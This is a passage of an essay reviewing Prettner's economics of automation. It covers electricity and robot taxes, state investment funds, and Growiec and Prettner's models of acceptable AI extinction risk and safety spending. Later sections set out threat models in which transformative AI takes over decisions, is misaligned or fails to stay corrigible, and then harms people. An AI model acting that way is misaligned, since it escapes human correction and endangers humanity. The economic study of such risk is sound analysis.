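where t is the rate of any robot tax already in force. If the condition fails, a higher electricity tax encourages automation instead.

Gasteiger and colleagues compare two figures to argue that industrial robots use more energy per dollar than other manufacturing capital. An average robot costs $150,000 and uses 21,915 kilowatt-hours a year for 14 years, or 2.05 kilowatt-hours per dollar over its life. The capital stock of US manufacturing used 1.54 kilowatt-hours per dollar in 2018. However, the second figure covers only one year. In one year, a robot uses about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per dollar, roughly a tenth of the manufacturing figure. The manufacturing figure also includes energy from all sources, such as gas burned in furnaces, not just electricity. The calculation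 therefore gives no reason to think that an electricity tax would discourage industrial robots in particular.

The question is still open for AI, and Gasteiger and colleagues accept that answering it requires more research. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, some 1.5 percent of the world's total, but the condition depends on consumption per dollar of capital, which may be low because servers are expensive.

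An electricity tax also falls on other users of power. In the model, it makes traditional capital more expensive, including the machines that make workers productive. Outside the model, it would raise costs for households, hospitals and railways, and discourage people from replacing petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones. A government could exempt some users or tax only data centres, but it would then have to decide again what counts as automation. Data centres can also move abroad, as robots can.

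The paper finds that, under one condition, the two taxes shift investment in the same direction. This result does not cover how the government uses the revenue or the effects on growth or welfare. The recommendation goes a little further, describing an electricity tax as a possible "suitable alternative" because it is easier to administer and also addresses environmental damage. Prettner thus remains doubtful about a robot tax, while his interest has moved towards taxes on energy and emissions.

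### Who should own the machines?

If the income from automation goes to owners, governments can try to make more people owners. In 2018 Geiger and colleagues saw this as possibly the key to limiting inequality. They expected little from subsidies for saving, since poorer households have little left to save, while the tenth of German households with the highest incomes save around 40 percent of their income. Paying part of wages in company shares would not reach the unemployed or public employees, and workers whose firm went bankrupt would lose their savings along with their jobs.

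Geiger and colleagues were more interested in a proposal by the economist Giacomo Corneo for a state investment fund. The German government would borrow cheaply, invest 30 to 50 percent of a year's national output in shares, and pay every citizen the same dividend, about €1,000 a year. Geiger and colleagues considered the dividend too small to offset all the effects of automation on inequality. In light of the work with Strulik, paying everyone has an advantage because graduates receive the dividend too, so it takes less away from the reward for studying than a payment only to people without a degree would.

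They were sceptical of replacing social insurance with an unconditional basic income. It was unclear how the basic income would be funded, and people who are chronically ill or need care could end up with less than they need. If people value work for its own sake, subsidising jobs might do more good.

They also looked for a tax base that would hold up as labour's share of income falls, since capital can move abroad. Value-added tax raises a lot of money but takes a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's. The American economist Robert Frank has proposed a progressive tax on each household's income minus its savings. Geiger and colleagues doubted that a government could rebuild its tax system around such a tax, and suggested extending existing taxes on goods that mainly richer people buy.

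By 2024, AI had added to Prettner's concern about ownership. Because the leading models are so expensive to train, he and his co-authors do not expect ownership to spread widely. They urge policymakers to make inequality in capital income "a key focus".

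## How much extinction risk would he accept for faster growth?

Prettner's work on wages and taxes assumes that people will be around to share the gains from automation. Growiec and Prettner (2025) drop that assumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for AI that makes its economy grow many times faster, and how much it should pay to remove the risk. Jakub Growiec is a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics. Their April 2026 revision of the paper changed the main result substantially.

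### Four steps to doom

The paper is about transformative AI (TAI), which can do every economically valuable task better than humans. That is a somewhat higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which most definitions require only to match people. The term p(doom) stands for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner split it into four probabilities:

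- p1: TAI arrives within a chosen period.
- p2: It takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p3: It is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humankind.
- p4: It starts out aligned but is not corrigible, meaning that its goals do not adapt properly to new information or do not survive its own upgrades.

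Doom can come from misalignment at the start or from a later failure of an aligned system, so

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. If TAI is certain to arrive, has an 80 percent chance of taking over, and p3 and p4 are 10 percent each, p(doom) is 15 percent. Although p(doom) is similar in the two cases, the chance of "cornucopia", a takeover that goes well, is 6 percent in the first and 65 percent in the second. Growiec and Prettner offer these numbers only as illustrations, because nobody has surveyed experts on the four steps separately.

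AI safety researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. After a takeover, nobody can do either, so in this paper a corrigible TAI has to correct itself.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which a takeover could end badly. The TAI may not care about people and use their energy and materials for something else. Its goal may leave out something people need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them, such as a new addictive drug. Rapid growth may have side effects that build up until they are lethal. Or the TAI may stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

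Even the good outcome depends on how "flourishing" is defined. A TAI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living, while one that maximised average welfare might keep the population small through birth control or killing. The paper concludes that many people could fare badly under a TAI that was aligned in principle.

### Why growth would follow computing power

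The growth mechanism extends Prettner's 2019 model, in which capital that replaces workers lets an economy grow just by accumulating more of it. In the extended model, production needs hardware to perform physical actions and software to supply the instructions, and neither is much use without the other. People supply some of the instructions by thinking, and computers supply the rest.

As long as some thinking requires a person, the supply of human thought limits output, however many computers there are. Once AI can do all the thinking, twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of the software, so output grows in proportion to the stock of computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put the historical growth of computing power at 20 to 30 percent a year and assume that energy and other inputs keep up.

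They also argue that this growth requires a takeover, because slow people would otherwise hold up tasks such as management and politics. Firms and armies that keep people in charge would lose to rivals that don't. This step is less secure than the rest of the argument, because in the 2019 model people decide how much to save and robots still drive growth. Slow human decisions would surely reduce the extra growth, but it is not obvious that they would eliminate nearly all of it.

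The assumption matters because the paper compares 30 percent growth after a takeover with 1.75 percent growth without one. If people could stay in charge and have 5 percent growth, they would have less reason to risk extinction.

### The acceptable risk

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who values consumption C according to the formula

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ is risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C. Being dead has a value of zero. The planner discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, adds it up with and without TAI, and builds TAI if the expected total is higher. With ρ at 3 percent, the results are:

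| Risk aversion θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but its table and its closing discussion both give 0.28 percent.)

At a 3 percent discount rate, everything that happens after year 196 carries 0.28 percent of the weight of the whole future. Certain extinction in year 196 is therefore about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of extinction now.

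If the danger comes from a TAI that turns out not to be corrigible after 50 years, the planner accepts a risk of about 1.2 percent, assuming a tiny immediate risk as well. If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, the paper's answer is that TAI should "never" be developed. This is slightly too strong, because the planner always prefers a riskless TAI to none and so must accept some minute risk. If the yearly risk instead levels off, the planner accepts at most about 0.009 percent a year.

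The choice of θ matters so much because it determines whether the value of consumption has a ceiling. With θ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so an economy that grows twentyfold in ten years brings a huge gain. With θ at 1.5, welfare can never exceed 2, and in the paper's calculation people today are already at 1.99. Even infinite wealth would raise their welfare by less than half a percent, which is too little to justify much risk of death.

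Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour are in that range. Their main case was originally 2, and changing it to 1.5 raised the acceptable risk about 240 times. Growiec's February 2026 slides, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still gave the old threshold of one in a hundred thousand.

They acknowledge that the same parameter describes both how much people want to smooth their consumption over time, which economists can study, and how willing humanity is to risk extinction, which economists can't study.

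### How rich are people today?

The results also depend on starting consumption, C0, which the paper describes only as today's level. It is possible to work out the number from the results. When θ is 1, lifetime welfare with growth rate g is ln C0/ρ + g/ρ². Setting expected welfare with TAI equal to welfare without it gives

acceptable risk = (0.3 − 0.0175)/(0.03 × ln C0 + 0.3)

For this to equal 45 percent, C0 must be about 47,000. The same number also reproduces the results for θ at 1.5 and 2.

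The unit of consumption matters here, unlike in most economic models, because the formula gives a value of zero, the same as death, when C equals 1. Growiec and Prettner therefore interpret 1 as the minimum a person needs to survive. A C0 of 47,000 then means that people today consume 47,000 times the subsistence level, which can't be right. The number looks like yearly consumption in dollars in a rich country, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

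If subsistence costs $1,000 a year instead, C0 is 47. People are then further from the ceiling and have more to gain from growth. In the main case, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent, and the earliest acceptable date of certain extinction moves from 196 years away to about 81.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones offers a way to check which version is more realistic. He uses the value Americans place on their safety to estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it is worth about 430 times yearly consumption in the main case and about 12 times with C0 at 47. The last column of the next table uses the C0 that matches Jones's estimate of six times.

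| θ | Acceptable risk, C0 = 47,000 | C0 = 47 | Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 8% |

This undermines the claim that a society with realistic risk aversion would accept almost no risk, but it does not make TAI a good bet. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put p(doom) at roughly 10 to 25 percent. Those figures are close to or above the corrected thresholds when θ is 1.5. The chance of doom once TAI has taken over must be at least as high as the overall p(doom).

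### What Jones does differently

Jones had asked much the same question two years earlier. In his model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt the AI, and are permanently safe from it if they survive. With growth of 10 percent a year, he finds that the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent when θ is close to 1 and 4.9 percent when θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner add dangers that arrive later or build up gradually, which matter if an AI can behave well for decades before it fails.

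Jones considers the possibility that AI might cure diseases, a benefit that Growiec and Prettner leave out of their calculations. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at θ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. The ceiling on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to longer lives.

Growiec and Prettner reply that TAI might increase other dangers as well as reduce them, for instance by designing pathogens. They add that natural extinction risks are tiny compared with those from an unsafe TAI. This is a good answer to someone who wants AI to protect humanity from asteroids, but a poor one to Jones, because cancer and heart disease kill a great many people without threatening the species.

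The two papers also differ on how patience affects the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction because it cares more about future wealth. Their table shows this when θ is 1, but when θ is 1.5, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent as the discount rate drops from 3 to 0.2 percent. Jones also finds that patience lowers the acceptable risk when welfare has a ceiling and AI does not lengthen lives, because a patient society then puts more value on the future it could lose and gains little from getting rich sooner.

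### What safety would be worth

If nobody can stop TAI, the planner can still pay to make it safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to guarantee cornucopia. They use θ = 1, the least risk-averse case with log or bounded utility. People would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to avoid certain extinction after 100 years. If p3 and p4 are only 1 percent each, they would still give up about 25 percent.

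For an immediate risk p, the share is

1 − exp(−p × (ln C0 + g/ρ))

With C0 at 47, removing the 10 percent risk is still worth 75 percent of consumption, so this part of the paper hardly depends on the starting level.

The payments are less painful than they sound. An economy growing at 30 percent a year multiplies its consumption eightfold in seven years, so people who give up seven eighths of it still consume as much as they did seven years earlier. They are paying out of the wealth that TAI creates, so we can infer little from the calculation about what they could afford before it arrives.

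Growiec and Prettner contrast these sums with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". The comparison is incomplete, because the model estimates the value of complete safety, which nobody knows how to achieve. A budget should depend on how much risk each extra dollar removes. Still, by the same formula, cutting the immediate risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about 2 percent of consumption a year, so research would not have to be very effective to justify spending far more than $50 million.

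Jones's later work on safety spending supports a similar conclusion, though its figures are smaller. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of economic output a year and finds an average of 8 percent across many scenarios.

### Objections from referees and critics

Growiec says that seven journals rejected the paper without sending it to referees, and that referees at an eighth rejected it. He lists it on his web page, *AI Doom*, as published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026.

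The referees complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that they have to be subjective, since there are no past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI, and that the argument does not rely on any particular value. He is right about the thresholds, which depend only on preferences and growth rates. But the conclusion that humanity is running too much risk requires some estimate of the actual risk to compare with those thresholds.

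One referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract because they gave no technical or institutional way of achieving either. Growiec answered that nobody has solved alignment, so there is no method to describe. That is a fair answer for a calculation about outcomes, but a less satisfying defence of the call for more spending, which depends on having something useful to spend the money on.

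Growiec also reports the criticism that the paper was too absolute in assuming that a takeover could never be reversed. He replied with a joke about action heroes, but the paper gives a reason for the assumption, which is that people could not catch up because AI would improve so much faster than they do. A chance of regaining control would lower p(doom) without changing how high a p(doom) is acceptable.

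James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster technological progress, objected in March 2025 that the conclusions rest on assumptions about risk and future value that nobody can prove, and that changing them slightly changes the advice. The effect of C0 supports his objection to the thresholds, but not to the case for spending more on safety.

Growiec and Prettner suspect that a few unusually risk-tolerant political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the real decision. Their description of Altman, Amodei and Musk as staying on a path of "unabated" development is now out of date. Axios reported in December 2026, in *AI leaders beg*, that Amodei had called for a slowdown that September and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the call. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and the companies have continued to release stronger models.

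### Why a warning might backfire

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who learn of a threat to their survival may spend less on preventing it, because the threat makes them less patient.

Someone who may die before next year has a reason to consume now. For a purely selfish person, it makes no difference whether the danger is a heart attack or the end of the world. But most people care about their children, and children will still be there to enjoy what a parent saved. If m is the yearly risk of individual death, M the yearly risk of extinction and b the birth rate, a family that values its descendants as much as itself multiplies next year's welfare by

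(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

When births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and only 1 − M remains. The family can insure against individual deaths by having children, but it has no insurance against extinction.

If people come to believe that the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the weight that a family of constant size puts on benefits 50 years away falls from 95 to 36 percent. Projects with distant benefits, such as cutting carbon emissions, then look much less worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner see this as a vicious circle, because a higher risk makes people less patient and therefore less willing to invest in reducing it. The same effect appears in the p(doom) paper's main case, where raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent brings the earliest acceptable date of certain extinction forward from 196 years away to 118.

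They allow one exception: people may support a measure if they believe it will actually lower the risk. This exception is broad, because the purpose of any safety measure is to lower the risk. Suppose a society enjoys one unit of welfare a year and discounts the future at 3 percent for reasons other than extinction risk. Eliminating a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent raises its total welfare by a third, and eliminating a risk of 3 percent doubles it. Decisive measures therefore become more attractive as the danger grows. The paradox applies to small measures that leave most of the danger in place. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth less than half as much when the starting risk is 3 percent as when it is 1 percent.

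The paper is pure theory and does not test whether people who worry about extinction save less or care less about the future. It recommends persuading people that a specific measure would work, such as pausing the development of dangerous capabilities, and relying on binding commitments that impatient governments can't easily abandon. Its examples of such commitments are international carbon pricing, coordination on AI safety and enforceable treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.
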